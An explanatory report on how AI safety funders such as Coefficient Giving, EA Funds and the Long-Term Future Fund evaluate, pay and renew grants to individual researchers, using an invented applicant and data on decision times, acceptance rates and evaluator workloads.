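# How funders evaluate and renew grants to individual researchers

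## What a funder has to decide about one researcher

An individual grant is money that a funder pays to one researcher rather than to an employer or laboratory, usually to cover living costs for a fixed period. Most research funding instead goes from an agency or foundation to a university, which employs the scientist. Individual grants are common in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropic funds in this field often pay people for six to twelve months at a time. Many recipients are independent researchers, who have no employer and live on grants, savings or donations. As the money runs out, the funder has to decide whether to offer a renewal, which is a further grant to continue the same person's work.

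In biomedical science, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renews project grants every few years, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for longer terms. Economists have measured how such arrangements affect research. The worry is that short grants push researchers towards safer and quicker problems.

### One application, from submission to renewal

Ruth Halloran, an invented applicant, left a programming job eight months ago. She has written one blog post and has some unfinished experiments on whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. She asks for $60,000 to work on the question for 12 months.

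Submitting an application is easy. On its application page, *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the group of charitable funds called EA Funds offers a form that takes less than an hour, for sums from $1,000 to $500,000. A university scientist's application would arrive partly vetted, since a department hired the person and a research office checked the budget, but nobody has done this for Ruth.

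An evaluator, the person who investigates applications and recommends decisions, then screens hers quickly to see whether it deserves more time. Evaluators usually use publications as a shortcut, but she has none. Quick screening can also leave most applications still under consideration. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by an online funding platform, reports on a $1 million round that a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, ran in 2026. Reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, about a quarter, and endorsed 91. Grants went to 33, about 6 per cent of the total.

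The funder then investigates the application. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers the plan, the likely obstacles, and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller sum. Smaller funds use lighter methods. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), according to its *Our grantmaking process*, one principal investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other fund managers read the assessment and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average clears a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Because the others score after reading the first opinion, that opinion probably counts for more than its share of the average.

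A funder has to decide how much time to spend evaluating Ruth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from Coefficient, says a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour. At this rate, a $2 million grant to an institute merits about 130 hours, and Ruth's stipend merits four. Reading her code, learning enough of the subfield to judge it and calling two referees could easily take longer.

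After an evaluator approves a grant, lawyers and administrators take over. Unlike a registered charity, a private person has no legal duty to spend money on charitable purposes, so the funder has to satisfy itself that the payment serves such a purpose. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which long specialised in small grants and closed in August 2026, lists grants to individuals among those that were legally complex. Many of the complex grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the fund's parent charity. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds gave priority to registered American and British charities and asked individuals to allow extra time, according to a notice on its page *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*. The legal checks mainly delay grants to individuals and seldom reverse a decision.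 More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approves are paid.

Coefficient Giving pays individuals as quickly as US nonprofits and faster than universities. In 2024 its median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for foreign ones. Tax is more difficult for individuals. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* (EV was then the funds' parent charity) says that many countries treat a grant that is someone's main income as self-employment earnings, which the grantee has to declare and pay tax on. Funders outside AI safety also leave tax to recipients. The Getty, an art foundation in California, withholds nothing from stipends and expects recipients to file their own returns, according to its *US Citizen or Legal Permanent Resident Taxes*. Ruth's $60,000 is therefore worth less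 than a $60,000 salary, and the evaluator has no employer's pay scale to check her budget against.

The researcher then works without a supervisor. Coefficient's investigators commonly ask grantees for an update every six months, by phone or on a form, but skip this for some small grants. Coefficient does not ask for written reports by default, but the law sometimes requires them, typically for grants to individuals, so individuals may have more paperwork than organizations even though they have less administrative help.

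To renew a grant, Coefficient investigates again, much as it did the first time but with more weight on progress, and sometimes more quickly. Suppose the second investigation takes the usual one to three months, internal approval takes a week or two, and payment takes 22 days. To avoid a gap in her income, Ruth has to apply two to four months before her money runs out, so the funder will judge her on eight to ten months of work. This period, from the start of the grant to the renewal application, is the evidence window. On a six-month grant, the same delays leave a window of two to four months, part of which the researcher spends getting started.

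### Four problems

Ruth's case involves scarce evaluator time, slow decisions, speculative or unpublished work, and uncertain renewal. The funders in this report have tried to solve these problems.

People in the field disagree about how much evaluator time matters. Coefficient's recruiting post argued that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander objected in the comments that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for which he has evaluated applications, hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions after a month or two of work. If that method works, he argued, Coefficient could copy it, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop using it. The post's author replied that some good organisations were waiting for renewal because no one had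 time to investigate them, and that Coefficient could not re-examine every grantee every few months. *Closing the LTFF* doubted that evaluator time was the largest obstacle to spending billions well, and put more weight on noticing important considerations that others underrate. But it accepted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, so both accounts agree that evaluator time matters for grants of Ruth's size.

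Applicants can wait anywhere from a few days to several months for a decision. Manifund lists an average of 5 days for the smallest grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began funding people at scale in 2026, and 12 days for BlueDot's career transition grants. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, gives a time of six to eight weeks but currently warns of longer waits. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open call for training programmes and similar work. An institution can usually keep paying its staff while it waits, but Ruth is living on savings, and a strong applicant in her position may take a job before the answer comes.

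Speculative work is hard to judge, even for an evaluator with plenty of time, because an untested idea has no results to inspect and the few people able to assess it may be the applicant's friends or rivals. Uncertain renewal adds to the problem, since a researcher who must have something to show by month eight has a reason to pick a problem that will produce it by then. Most of the good evidence on whether researchers actually do this comes from biomedicine.

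### Hits-based giving and the two errors

Many funders in this field respond to the uncertainty by expecting less of each grant. In hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little because it expects a few large successes to make up for the rest, as venture capitalists do with start-ups. EA Funds applies the idea to small sums through its *Transformative AI Fund*, and describes the money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

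Suppose a funder backs ten people like Ruth at $60,000 each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth produces a result the funder would have paid $2 million for. The grants cost $600,000 in total, so the funder comes out $1.4 million ahead, even though nine of its ten decisions look like mistakes.

A funder can err by funding a failure, which costs $60,000 in this example, or by missing a success, which costs $1.94 million. Stricter screening might remove five of the nine failures and save $300,000. That is worthwhile only if the chance of also removing the success is below about 15 per cent (300,000 divided by 1,940,000), and few evaluators could be confident of that when judging unpublished work. The calculation changes if the budget is tight, because the saved money can then go to five other applicants, who may include a success. It also leaves out harmful research, which can cause losses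 larger than the grant.

Funders also notice bad grants more easily than mistaken rejections. They see when a researcher they funded fails, but they rarely learn what became of the people they turned down. Someone who leaves the field after a rejection never produces the work that would have shown the rejection was a mistake.

The platform Manifund argued in a fundraising appeal, *Regranting in 2026* (2026), that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a programme's value. Its example is $143,000 that four people gave through Manifund in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. The case shows that a small early grant can precede a much larger one, but it is weak evidence that Manifund's grantors choose well, because Manifund picked the example afterwards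 and counts a later grant, rather than a research finding, as the success. Calculating a hit rate would also require counting the grants that failed.

Hits-based giving makes renewal even harder. If most good bets fail, a year without results is only weak evidence that the bet was bad. A funder that drops everyone who has no results at month nine will also drop some researchers who would have succeeded later.

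### Who funds AI safety in 2026

Manifund gives the following figures for the main funders as of 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses from public information. "Est." marks amounts Manifund estimated or extrapolated. Most other amounts for 2026 are the funders' own plans. Several staff numbers are also estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff | General applications |
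|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M (est.) | 3 | no |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | not listed | $200M | 18 | no |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | not listed | $100M | 11 | no |
| Astralis Foundation (pools several donors) | not listed | not listed | $100M | 12 | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 | yes |
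| Lightcone Commons (new in 2026) | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (est.) | not listed | $40M | 1 | no |
| Schmidt Sciences (mainly academic research) | $10M | 27 | $20M (est.) | 2 | no |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | about 0 | $11M (est.) | 1 | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (new in 2026) | not listed | not listed | $10M (est.) | 2 | yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M (est.) | 2 | yes |
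| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 | yes |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025, though the 2026 figure includes some double counting where one funder gives through another. The six funders that take general applications expect to give only $142 million, about 8 per cent of the 2026 total. Coefficient also runs some open calls, but in September 2026 it handed its career development and transition programme to BlueDot, where Ruth would now probably apply. By November BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000.

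Based on the table, Coefficient made about 3 listed grants per full-time employee in 2025, and Manifund made 72. Coefficient still gave more money per employee, about $5.5 million compared with $3 million at Manifund, because its average grant was about $1.8 million, while the average Manifund project received about $41,000.

The staff also do different jobs. Coefficient's investigators spend months on a grant, and they spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist. At Manifund, donors and regrantors (chosen individuals who make grants on their own judgement) do much of the choosing, but they are not counted as staff. The ratio is also unstable. In the summer of 2026 the same bulletin credited Manifund with 234 grants and one employee for 2025. The later revision cut the ratio by two thirds, although nothing had changed in what Manifund did that year. No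 version of the ratio measures whether the grants were good.

### The Alignment Project

A public funder has made the same decisions with far more procedure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of applications. The £27 million available averages about £450,000 a project, several times what an individual grant usually pays. Companies contributed part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this funding did not influence selection.

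UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week to sort first-stage applications by relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. A separate panel judged the revised proposals, so that nobody assessed one they had helped to write. The plan allowed eight to ten weeks from deadline to decision, barely longer than the Transformative AI Fund's stated time for a much smaller grant.

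UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires lead applicants to hold an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, which excludes most PhD students from leading a project. AISI still welcomes independent researchers and will usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. Ruth could apply, but the grant would go to an institution, which would handle the legal checks and accounts. She would also need evidence of having delivered work in the field, because AISI considers approval less likely without it. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report, so somebody would have to cover the first month's costs.

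Alignment Project grants run for 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year, so they are often no longer than the stipends that independent researchers receive. Further funding is no more certain either, though a professor still has a salary between grants. When AISI announced the 60 awards, it said that the next round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

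## The Long-Term Future Fund and its part-time evaluators

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s evaluators, called fund managers, spent most of the week on other jobs, such as AI safety research or running an organisation. The fund opened in 2017, when few other funders worked in the field, and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million before it closed in August 2026. Applications roughly quadrupled between 2020 and early 2023, but fund managers still worked for the fund only a few hours a week, and some applicants waited months for an answer.

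### From fixed rounds to rolling applications

Until 2021 the fund ran about three rounds a year, each with a deadline. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021, and her first round was larger than earlier ones. Bergal's *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021) reports 129 applications, compared with 91 in April 2019. The managers turned down 33 of them without a full evaluation (a "desk rejection") and expected to fund 20 to 30 of the rest. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants worth $1.65 million since the previous November.

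Bergal then introduced rolling applications, which people can submit and managers can decide on at any time of year. She believed this brought in good projects that other funders missed because of their deadlines or narrower scope. The number of applications rose sharply.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 (one round) | 91 | 13 | 14% | $0.9M |
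| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | 19% | $5.4M paid |

The average grant barely changed, from about $38,000 in 2020 to $35,000 in the year to March 2023. The fund gave away seven times as much money by making nearly eight times as many grants, so it had far more decisions to make.

Managers worked between 3 and 10 hours a week for the fund, and Bergal suspected their hours were falling. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, hosted a public question-and-answer session in September 2023. At that session Oliver Habryka, a manager who also ran the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. That is about 3,000 hours a year, or 3.4 hours for each of the 878 applications. At the rate implied by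 Coefficient's recruiting post, Ruth's $60,000 stipend merited about four hours, so by that standard the fund was not badly short of time. The way it organised the work also caused delays.

### How the workload caused delays

Fixed rounds let managers plan for one busy stretch and then return to their jobs, whereas rolling applications spread the deadlines across the year. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund had nine managers in mid-2023, including five temporary guests, so each would have received about ten applications a month if they were split evenly. A manager working five hours a week for the fund could spend about two hours on each application, and would fall behind after one busy week at their main job.

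Most applications went to a single evaluator, and Bergal checked the decision. If the evaluator got busy, the application stalled, and probably only Bergal would notice. She also assigned applications and tracked deadlines while holding a job at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She had no formal authority over the other managers, so she could not count on them to work regular hours.

The managers also kept leaving, usually to concentrate on their main work. Two long-standing managers left after Bergal joined in 2020, and three more joined as permanent managers and left by 2023. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to its evaluator's time at the fund. If she spent 10 minutes checking the work of someone with two years' experience, she would spend about 40 checking the work of someone with six months' experience. Recruiting new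 managers therefore added to her work as chair at first, when she was already holding up decisions.

Decisions then became harder because money was short. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of the field's money, collapsed in November 2022. The fund then received more applications and raised its standard for funding. According to Bergal and colleagues, 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standard. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought the higher standard made managers deliberate longer because they were now choosing between stronger projects.

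By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. More evaluator hours would have done little for these grants, because the managers had already judged them good enough. Zhang said managers were waiting for donations or trying to pass applications to other funders, and that fundraising took time away from answering applicants. One person who had applied in late April emailed twice over the next four months without a reply, and a manager later apologised.

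The workload also reduced what outsiders could learn about the fund. Bergal stopped requiring managers to write detailed public explanations of grants so that they could spend the time on applications. She hoped they would write some anyway, but few did.

### Median and mean decision times

On its website, the fund promised an answer within eight weeks (56 days), and typically within four. Its median decision time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, and its mean over its whole history was 54 days. By both averages, the fund looks punctual.

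But many of the slower decisions must have been late. The median wait was 29 days, so the faster half of applicants waited at most 29 days on average. For the overall mean to reach 54 days, the slower half must have waited at least 79 days on average, more than three weeks beyond the promised limit. This calculation assumes that both figures cover the same period, and Bergal warned that the mean was unstable. Still, Zhang gave similar figures in September 2023, with a median of about one month and a mean of about two.

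The averages do not show how many people waited too long. The mean could be 54 days because nine in ten applicants heard after 29 days and the tenth after 279, or because two thirds heard after 29 days and the rest after 104. Bergal said that a small number of applications had taken a very long time, which fits the first pattern better.

The median also includes desk rejections, which are usually quick and accounted for about a quarter of applications in this period, so the typical serious applicant probably waited longer than 29 days. The figures may leave out people who were still waiting, since their decision times were not yet known.

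### The dispute over the delays

The researcher Ryan Carey criticised the fund during the September 2023 session. He pointed out that the site still promised a decision within eight weeks, although the average was about two months and presumably included easy cases. He had also heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails, weeks after the deadline, to find out what was happening. He argued that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

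Zhang called this last point very fair, but Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, disagreed. Parikh had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, and doubted they were faster. The LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time people, which kept its overheads low. A commenter with charity fundraising experience guessed that most institutional funders took three to six months. Habryka argued that the fund would have handled the basics well if its volume had not grown about fivefold in one or two years.

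Nobody in the exchange had figures for how quickly the other funders decided, so the claim that they were no faster rests on impressions. It also does not address Carey's main complaint, that the fund had missed its own deadline. Habryka's point about volume is stronger, though applications grew more gradually than he implied. They rose about fivefold from 2020, when the fund received about 18 a month, but only about 2.6-fold from late 2021. Another commenter replied that a fund should be able to adapt its systems within eight months to two years.

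Zhang said that the fund already had automatic deadline reminders. Once managers had missed one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next, so Zhang wanted to clear the backlog and make specific people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines. Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate timelines, but doubted that this would have raised its impact by more than 10 per cent. That estimate may understate the harm to applicants. Someone living on savings needs to know when to take another job, even if inaccurate timelines don't make the fund's grants any less successful.

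Applicants had few alternatives. Bergal estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for technical AI safety research at the time, and only one person there worked full-time on grants in that field.

### What the fund tried

Bergal had suggested several remedies before stepping down in 2023. The fund could hire more managers or a full-time chair, let several senior managers check decisions, return to grant rounds, or split into independent regrantors. The last option would have let decisions go ahead without the chair's check, but the fund never adopted it.

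Parikh warned in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that fund managers were hard to recruit and that new chairs would be too. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should take on fund work, and admitted that this made her worse at recruiting them. The fund advertised for a full-time chair, but by spring 2024 it had stopped taking applications without gaining a dedicated chair, and Parikh was chairing it. Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF, which gave the fund a full-time evaluator.

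The number of applications meanwhile fell to about 75 a month, and applicants' chances fell much further. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that the fund accepted 19.3 per cent of applications, or 23.7 per cent if desk rejections are left out. The equivalent figures for January 2022 to April 2023 were 37.4 and 50.0 per cent. (The 37.4 per cent is higher than the 30 per cent in the table for a similar period, perhaps because it omits undecided applications.)

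The higher standard, which peaked around September 2023, was probably the main cause of the decline. Zhang and colleagues reported that by spring 2024 the standard had returned to about its early 2023 level. A manager attributed part of the decline to spam, but desk rejections fell from about 25 to 19 per cent of applications, so most of the decline came from applications that the managers had seriously considered.

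In December 2024 the fund returned to grant rounds as a trial. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* gives three reasons for the change, which were to adjust the fund's standard to a changed funding environment, give donors clearer feedback and offer applicants predictable timelines. Applications were due by 15 February 2025 and decisions by 31 March. People with urgent projects could use a fast track but had a lower chance of success. The managers moved most of the promising applications they already held into the round, so some people who had applied under the rolling system had to wait until the end of March.

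The form also barred grants that ended after 31 August 2025, so a researcher paid from April could have received at most five months of support. The managers lifted this restriction for the LTFF around the time of the deadline.

People could still apply after the deadline, but their applications would wait for the next round. The fund had not set a date for that round, though Parikh wrote in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) that it would probably come in the following quarter. According to Manifund's figures, the fund made only 20 grants in 2025, totaling $1.2 million, about as much money as it gave in 2020.

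### Rolling applications and fixed rounds compared

Rounds make the wait predictable but usually longer. Suppose a fund holds three rounds a year and announces decisions 44 days after each deadline, as the LTFF planned in 2025. Someone who applies on the last day waits 44 days, but someone who misses the deadline by a day waits more than five months. If people become ready to apply evenly through the year, they wait an average of two months for the next deadline and about 105 days for a decision, nearly twice the LTFF's 54-day mean.

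A former grantee who had closed an AI safety organisation argued that certainty about when a decision will arrive matters more than speed. On this view, promising an answer in 90 days and giving it after 85 is better than promising 30 and taking 35. With a reliable deadline, the applicant can plan other work and does not have to wonder whether to send a reminder.

Rounds also make it easier to choose between projects. When a fund has a fixed sum and a complete list of applicants, it can rank them and fund the best ones until the money runs out. With rolling applications, a manager has to guess whether a better project will arrive next month and whether the fund will have money for it. The LTFF faced this problem in 2023, when it put grants on hold while it waited for donations.

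Supporters of rolling applications reply that some of the best projects need money quickly, and that evaluation times vary too much for a single deadline. They say that in a fixed round, easy cases wait for the rest, and the fund may reject difficult cases it has no time to finish evaluating.

A fund can set a deadline and still assess proposals as they arrive. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* set a deadline of 23 October 2026 for proposals about the role of middle-sized countries in AI. The foundation assessed proposals as they came in, and promised a first response within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Most of these grants were to be worth between $100,000 and $2 million, so its staff had to make far fewer decisions per dollar than the LTFF did.

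Rolling applications seem better than fixed rounds for individual grants, as long as the fund has steady money and someone responsible for answering on time. By 2023 the LTFF had neither, so fixed rounds would probably have suited it better.

### The case for part-time experts

The LTFF used part-time managers partly by choice. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time on technical work or building organisations. They rarely develop detailed views of a subject, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. They may also be slow to change their minds, because they have past commitments to the community and have to seek out new information that full-time researchers encounter in their work.

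Zhang made a similar case when describing the ideal chair. Based on the history of new scientific fields, Zhang thought funders should be good scientists in the field, though not necessarily the best. Otherwise, people who do not understand the research end up setting its direction.

A former manager of the fund disagreed and wanted it to hire people with more time and less expertise. Managers had considerable power but little time, training or supervision, and the fund recruited them from too small a group. The former manager had also become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles. An expert evaluator in a small field is likely to know many applicants, while a full-time evaluator from outside might know fewer.

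The drawbacks of part-time evaluation are easier to document than its benefits. The delays and departures are on record, but nobody has compared the fund's choices with those full-time staff would have made from the same applications. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations. That is some evidence that the fund chose well, but it does not show that part-time evaluation was the reason.

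A fund could also have full-time staff answer applicants, track deadlines and handle simple cases, and pay experts for a few hours' work on the difficult ones. The LTFF came closer to this after Zhang joined full-time, but it still depended on people who might prefer to do something else.

### Why the fund closed

One reason for closing the fund was that its managers had other opportunities that, Parikh wrote, felt more valuable than making grants directly. Parikh gave the example of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had started. High-volume funders had also appeared since 2017, so the managers could leave without abandoning the field.

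A second reason was that the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, had agreed in 2025 to merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* set a target date of 1 July that year. Most LTFF grants were straightforward for CEA, but the legally complex ones were often those that most excited Parikh. He had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought this was a reasonable choice for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself.

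Parikh also doubted that evaluator time was the main constraint on distributing billions of dollars. This does not contradict the evidence from 2023, when the fund was struggling to answer 90 mostly small applications a month.

The managers chose not to pass the fund's name to a new team. Parikh thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that their successors should build their own reputation. About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, went to start the new fund.

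### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August 2026, under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. The fund accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. EA Funds says the fund's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000.

A small full-time team runs it. At launch the team consisted of Lundin and a planned associate programme officer who would spend more than 80 per cent of their time on grantmaking, with support from the director of EA Funds and operations staff. Two people do not provide many more hours than the 1.5 full-time equivalents Habryka estimated for the LTFF, but they should keep track of applications more easily because grantmaking is their main job and they do not have to coordinate nine part-time managers.

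Lundin's team made fast and reliable answers a priority but declined to promise specific times at launch. The new fund now tells applicants that it expects to answer in six to eight weeks. That is longer than the LTFF's median of 29 days, and eight weeks is the limit that the LTFF often missed. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports with decision times, other measures and explanations of representative grants, and promised the first before the end of 2026. Percentiles would be more useful than an average, especially the time within which 95 per cent of applicants hear back. It would also help to include the number still waiting.

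According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the organisation has not applied its 2023 judgement of the LTFF to the new fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. Pending an evaluation, it lists the new fund as a programme that donors can support but does not recommend it.

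## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged speculative work and decided on renewals

Between 2019 and 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers published long explanations of their grants, until Bergal stopped requiring them. The managers often listed their doubts about projects they funded, but they wrote only about successful applications and showed each explanation to the grantee before publishing it.

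### Evidence in place of publications

When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took public questions in December 2020, Bergal described how she assessed people moving into AI safety from other technical fields. She checked whether their earlier work was impressive for its field and what their referees thought. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to her own impression after talking to the applicant. She did not expect a record in AI safety. She reasoned that if a newcomer turned out to be good, the fund had in some sense paid for a lifetime of research, so she set a lower bar than for a research project by someone she already knew.

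Unfinished work could help an applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) granted Lee Sharkey $44,668 to study ways of monitoring AI systems' internal processes in the year before his PhD. Its November 2020 grant report explains that Bergal found the preliminary work he had shared interesting and sent his proposal to several safety researchers, who thought the direction potentially promising. Ruth could offer her unfinished experiments as similar evidence.

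Adam Gleave, a manager who was then a PhD student in AI safety, evaluated Adam Shimi, whose doctorate was in another branch of computer science. Shimi's publications had only six citations, and Gleave did not know the field well enough to assess them. He relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a literature review. He also counted it in Shimi's favor that an established researcher was mentoring him for about an hour a week. The fund granted Shimi $60,000 for a year.

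The managers could make a small grant with very little evidence. Marc-Everin Carauleanu was almost unknown to them when he asked for $2,491 to write about how altruism evolved in humans. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, liked the idea and spoke to him. According to EA Funds, the managers applied a slightly lower standard because the sum was small.

Managers relied heavily on conversations with applicants for some early grants. In April 2019, one manager recommended three theoretical researchers partly because the manager learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. One of the three had co-founded a company with that manager. Years of conversation provide far more evidence about an applicant than a form does, but relying on that evidence favours people the managers already know.

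Habryka also distrusted publications as a measure of safety research. In *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020), he described researchers who had removed their papers' most important contributions to AI safety during peer review. He thought a blog post could be better evidence than the paper based on it.

Apart from obvious misfits, Bergal most often rejected applications because she thought the project would not be valuable enough even if it went well. Less often, she doubted that the applicant could carry it out. This is encouraging for Ruth, whose choice of question may matter more than her lack of papers.

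### Scores and cost-benefit estimates

In 2020 the managers used the same scoring scale as the ARM Fund and funded applications that averaged at least 2.5. Averaging allowed an enthusiastic minority to get a project funded. If two managers gave a project 5 and three gave it 1, it passed with 2.6, although most of the managers would have turned it down. If one of those three gave it −2 instead, the average fell to 2.0 and the project was not funded.

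Managers seldom made explicit cost-benefit estimates. Parikh guessed in 2023 that they did so for 5 to 20 per cent of grants, and Zhang and colleagues had no internal tool for it. Habryka had made estimates for whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers, but mostly applied rules of thumb to individual ones.

Zhang more often compared an application with a grant that only just merited funding. If a borderline grant cost $30,000, Zhang would ask whether two of them would do more good than Ruth's $60,000 project. This method avoids putting a dollar value on research that nobody has done yet. But it requires a consistent idea of what a borderline grant looks like, which must have been hard to maintain while the fund's standard was changing in 2022 and 2023.

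Gleave published one explicit estimate, for grants that top up PhD students' stipends. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would buy two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, he would be very keen to pay $50, weakly in favour of paying $100, and inclined to refuse at $200. These thresholds could be four times higher or lower depending on the student. The price he would accept could therefore vary sixteenfold with his opinion of the student, compared with a fourfold range in his estimate of the cost per hour.

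### Inside views and outside evidence

A manager can favour a project because they find the research idea convincing themselves (an inside view) or because of outside evidence, such as the applicant's past successes and the opinions of other researchers with good records. Zhang said in 2023 that some projects excited one manager while other managers thought them useless for reducing risk. Other projects convinced none of the managers, but the applicant had done useful work before or had strong endorsements. Managers disagreed about how much weight to give this outside evidence.

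In April 2019, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka doubted that this approach would solve the central problems, but he admired how Turner taught himself the subject in public, and researchers he trusted were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, he would probably not have recommended the grant.

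Habryka had become more open to the approach by the time of a second $30,000 grant in 2020. He recommended a third in 2021 with little further investigation. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for another year of Turner's research, by then on different topics. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but thought these grants were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

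Hubinger wanted to give researchers who had done good work "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue ideas that others did not find exciting. The fund paid $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher studying whether AI systems and humans form similar concepts. Hubinger found this project exciting, but would have supported Wentworth even without being convinced by it. Hubinger applied the same reasoning to a $3,273 grant for a newcomer who would work with a proven researcher.

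Outside evidence can correct a manager's mistakes, as it did when Habryka underestimated Turner's approach. Gathering it also takes less time than understanding a new theory. But in a small field, referees often share employers and assumptions, so three good references may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. A fund that relied only on references would seldom back an idea that most of the field had overlooked.

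Donors also influenced these choices. Gleave saw advantages in making grants that outsiders could understand, because this made the fund more accountable and donors knew much less than managers did. Habryka thought that pressure towards lower-risk grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. The fund received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little. A funder's own donors can therefore push it towards safe projects, however long its grants last.

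According to Habryka, by 2023 the managers were too busy to discuss many grants, so few disagreements came up. An unusual proposal's chances of funding probably depended more than before on which manager received it.

### Robert Miles

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. It doesn't state the period the grant covers, but one commenter at the time took it to be a year's pay. Miles's own YouTube videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for a larger channel, Computerphile, often passed 100,000. Habryka also valued his accuracy, his habit of consulting researchers, and his presentation of AI safety as a technical problem rather than a political one.

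Miles had applied in the previous round to make videos with a teaching project that Habryka had doubts about. Habryka preferred that Miles make his own videos but left the choice to him.

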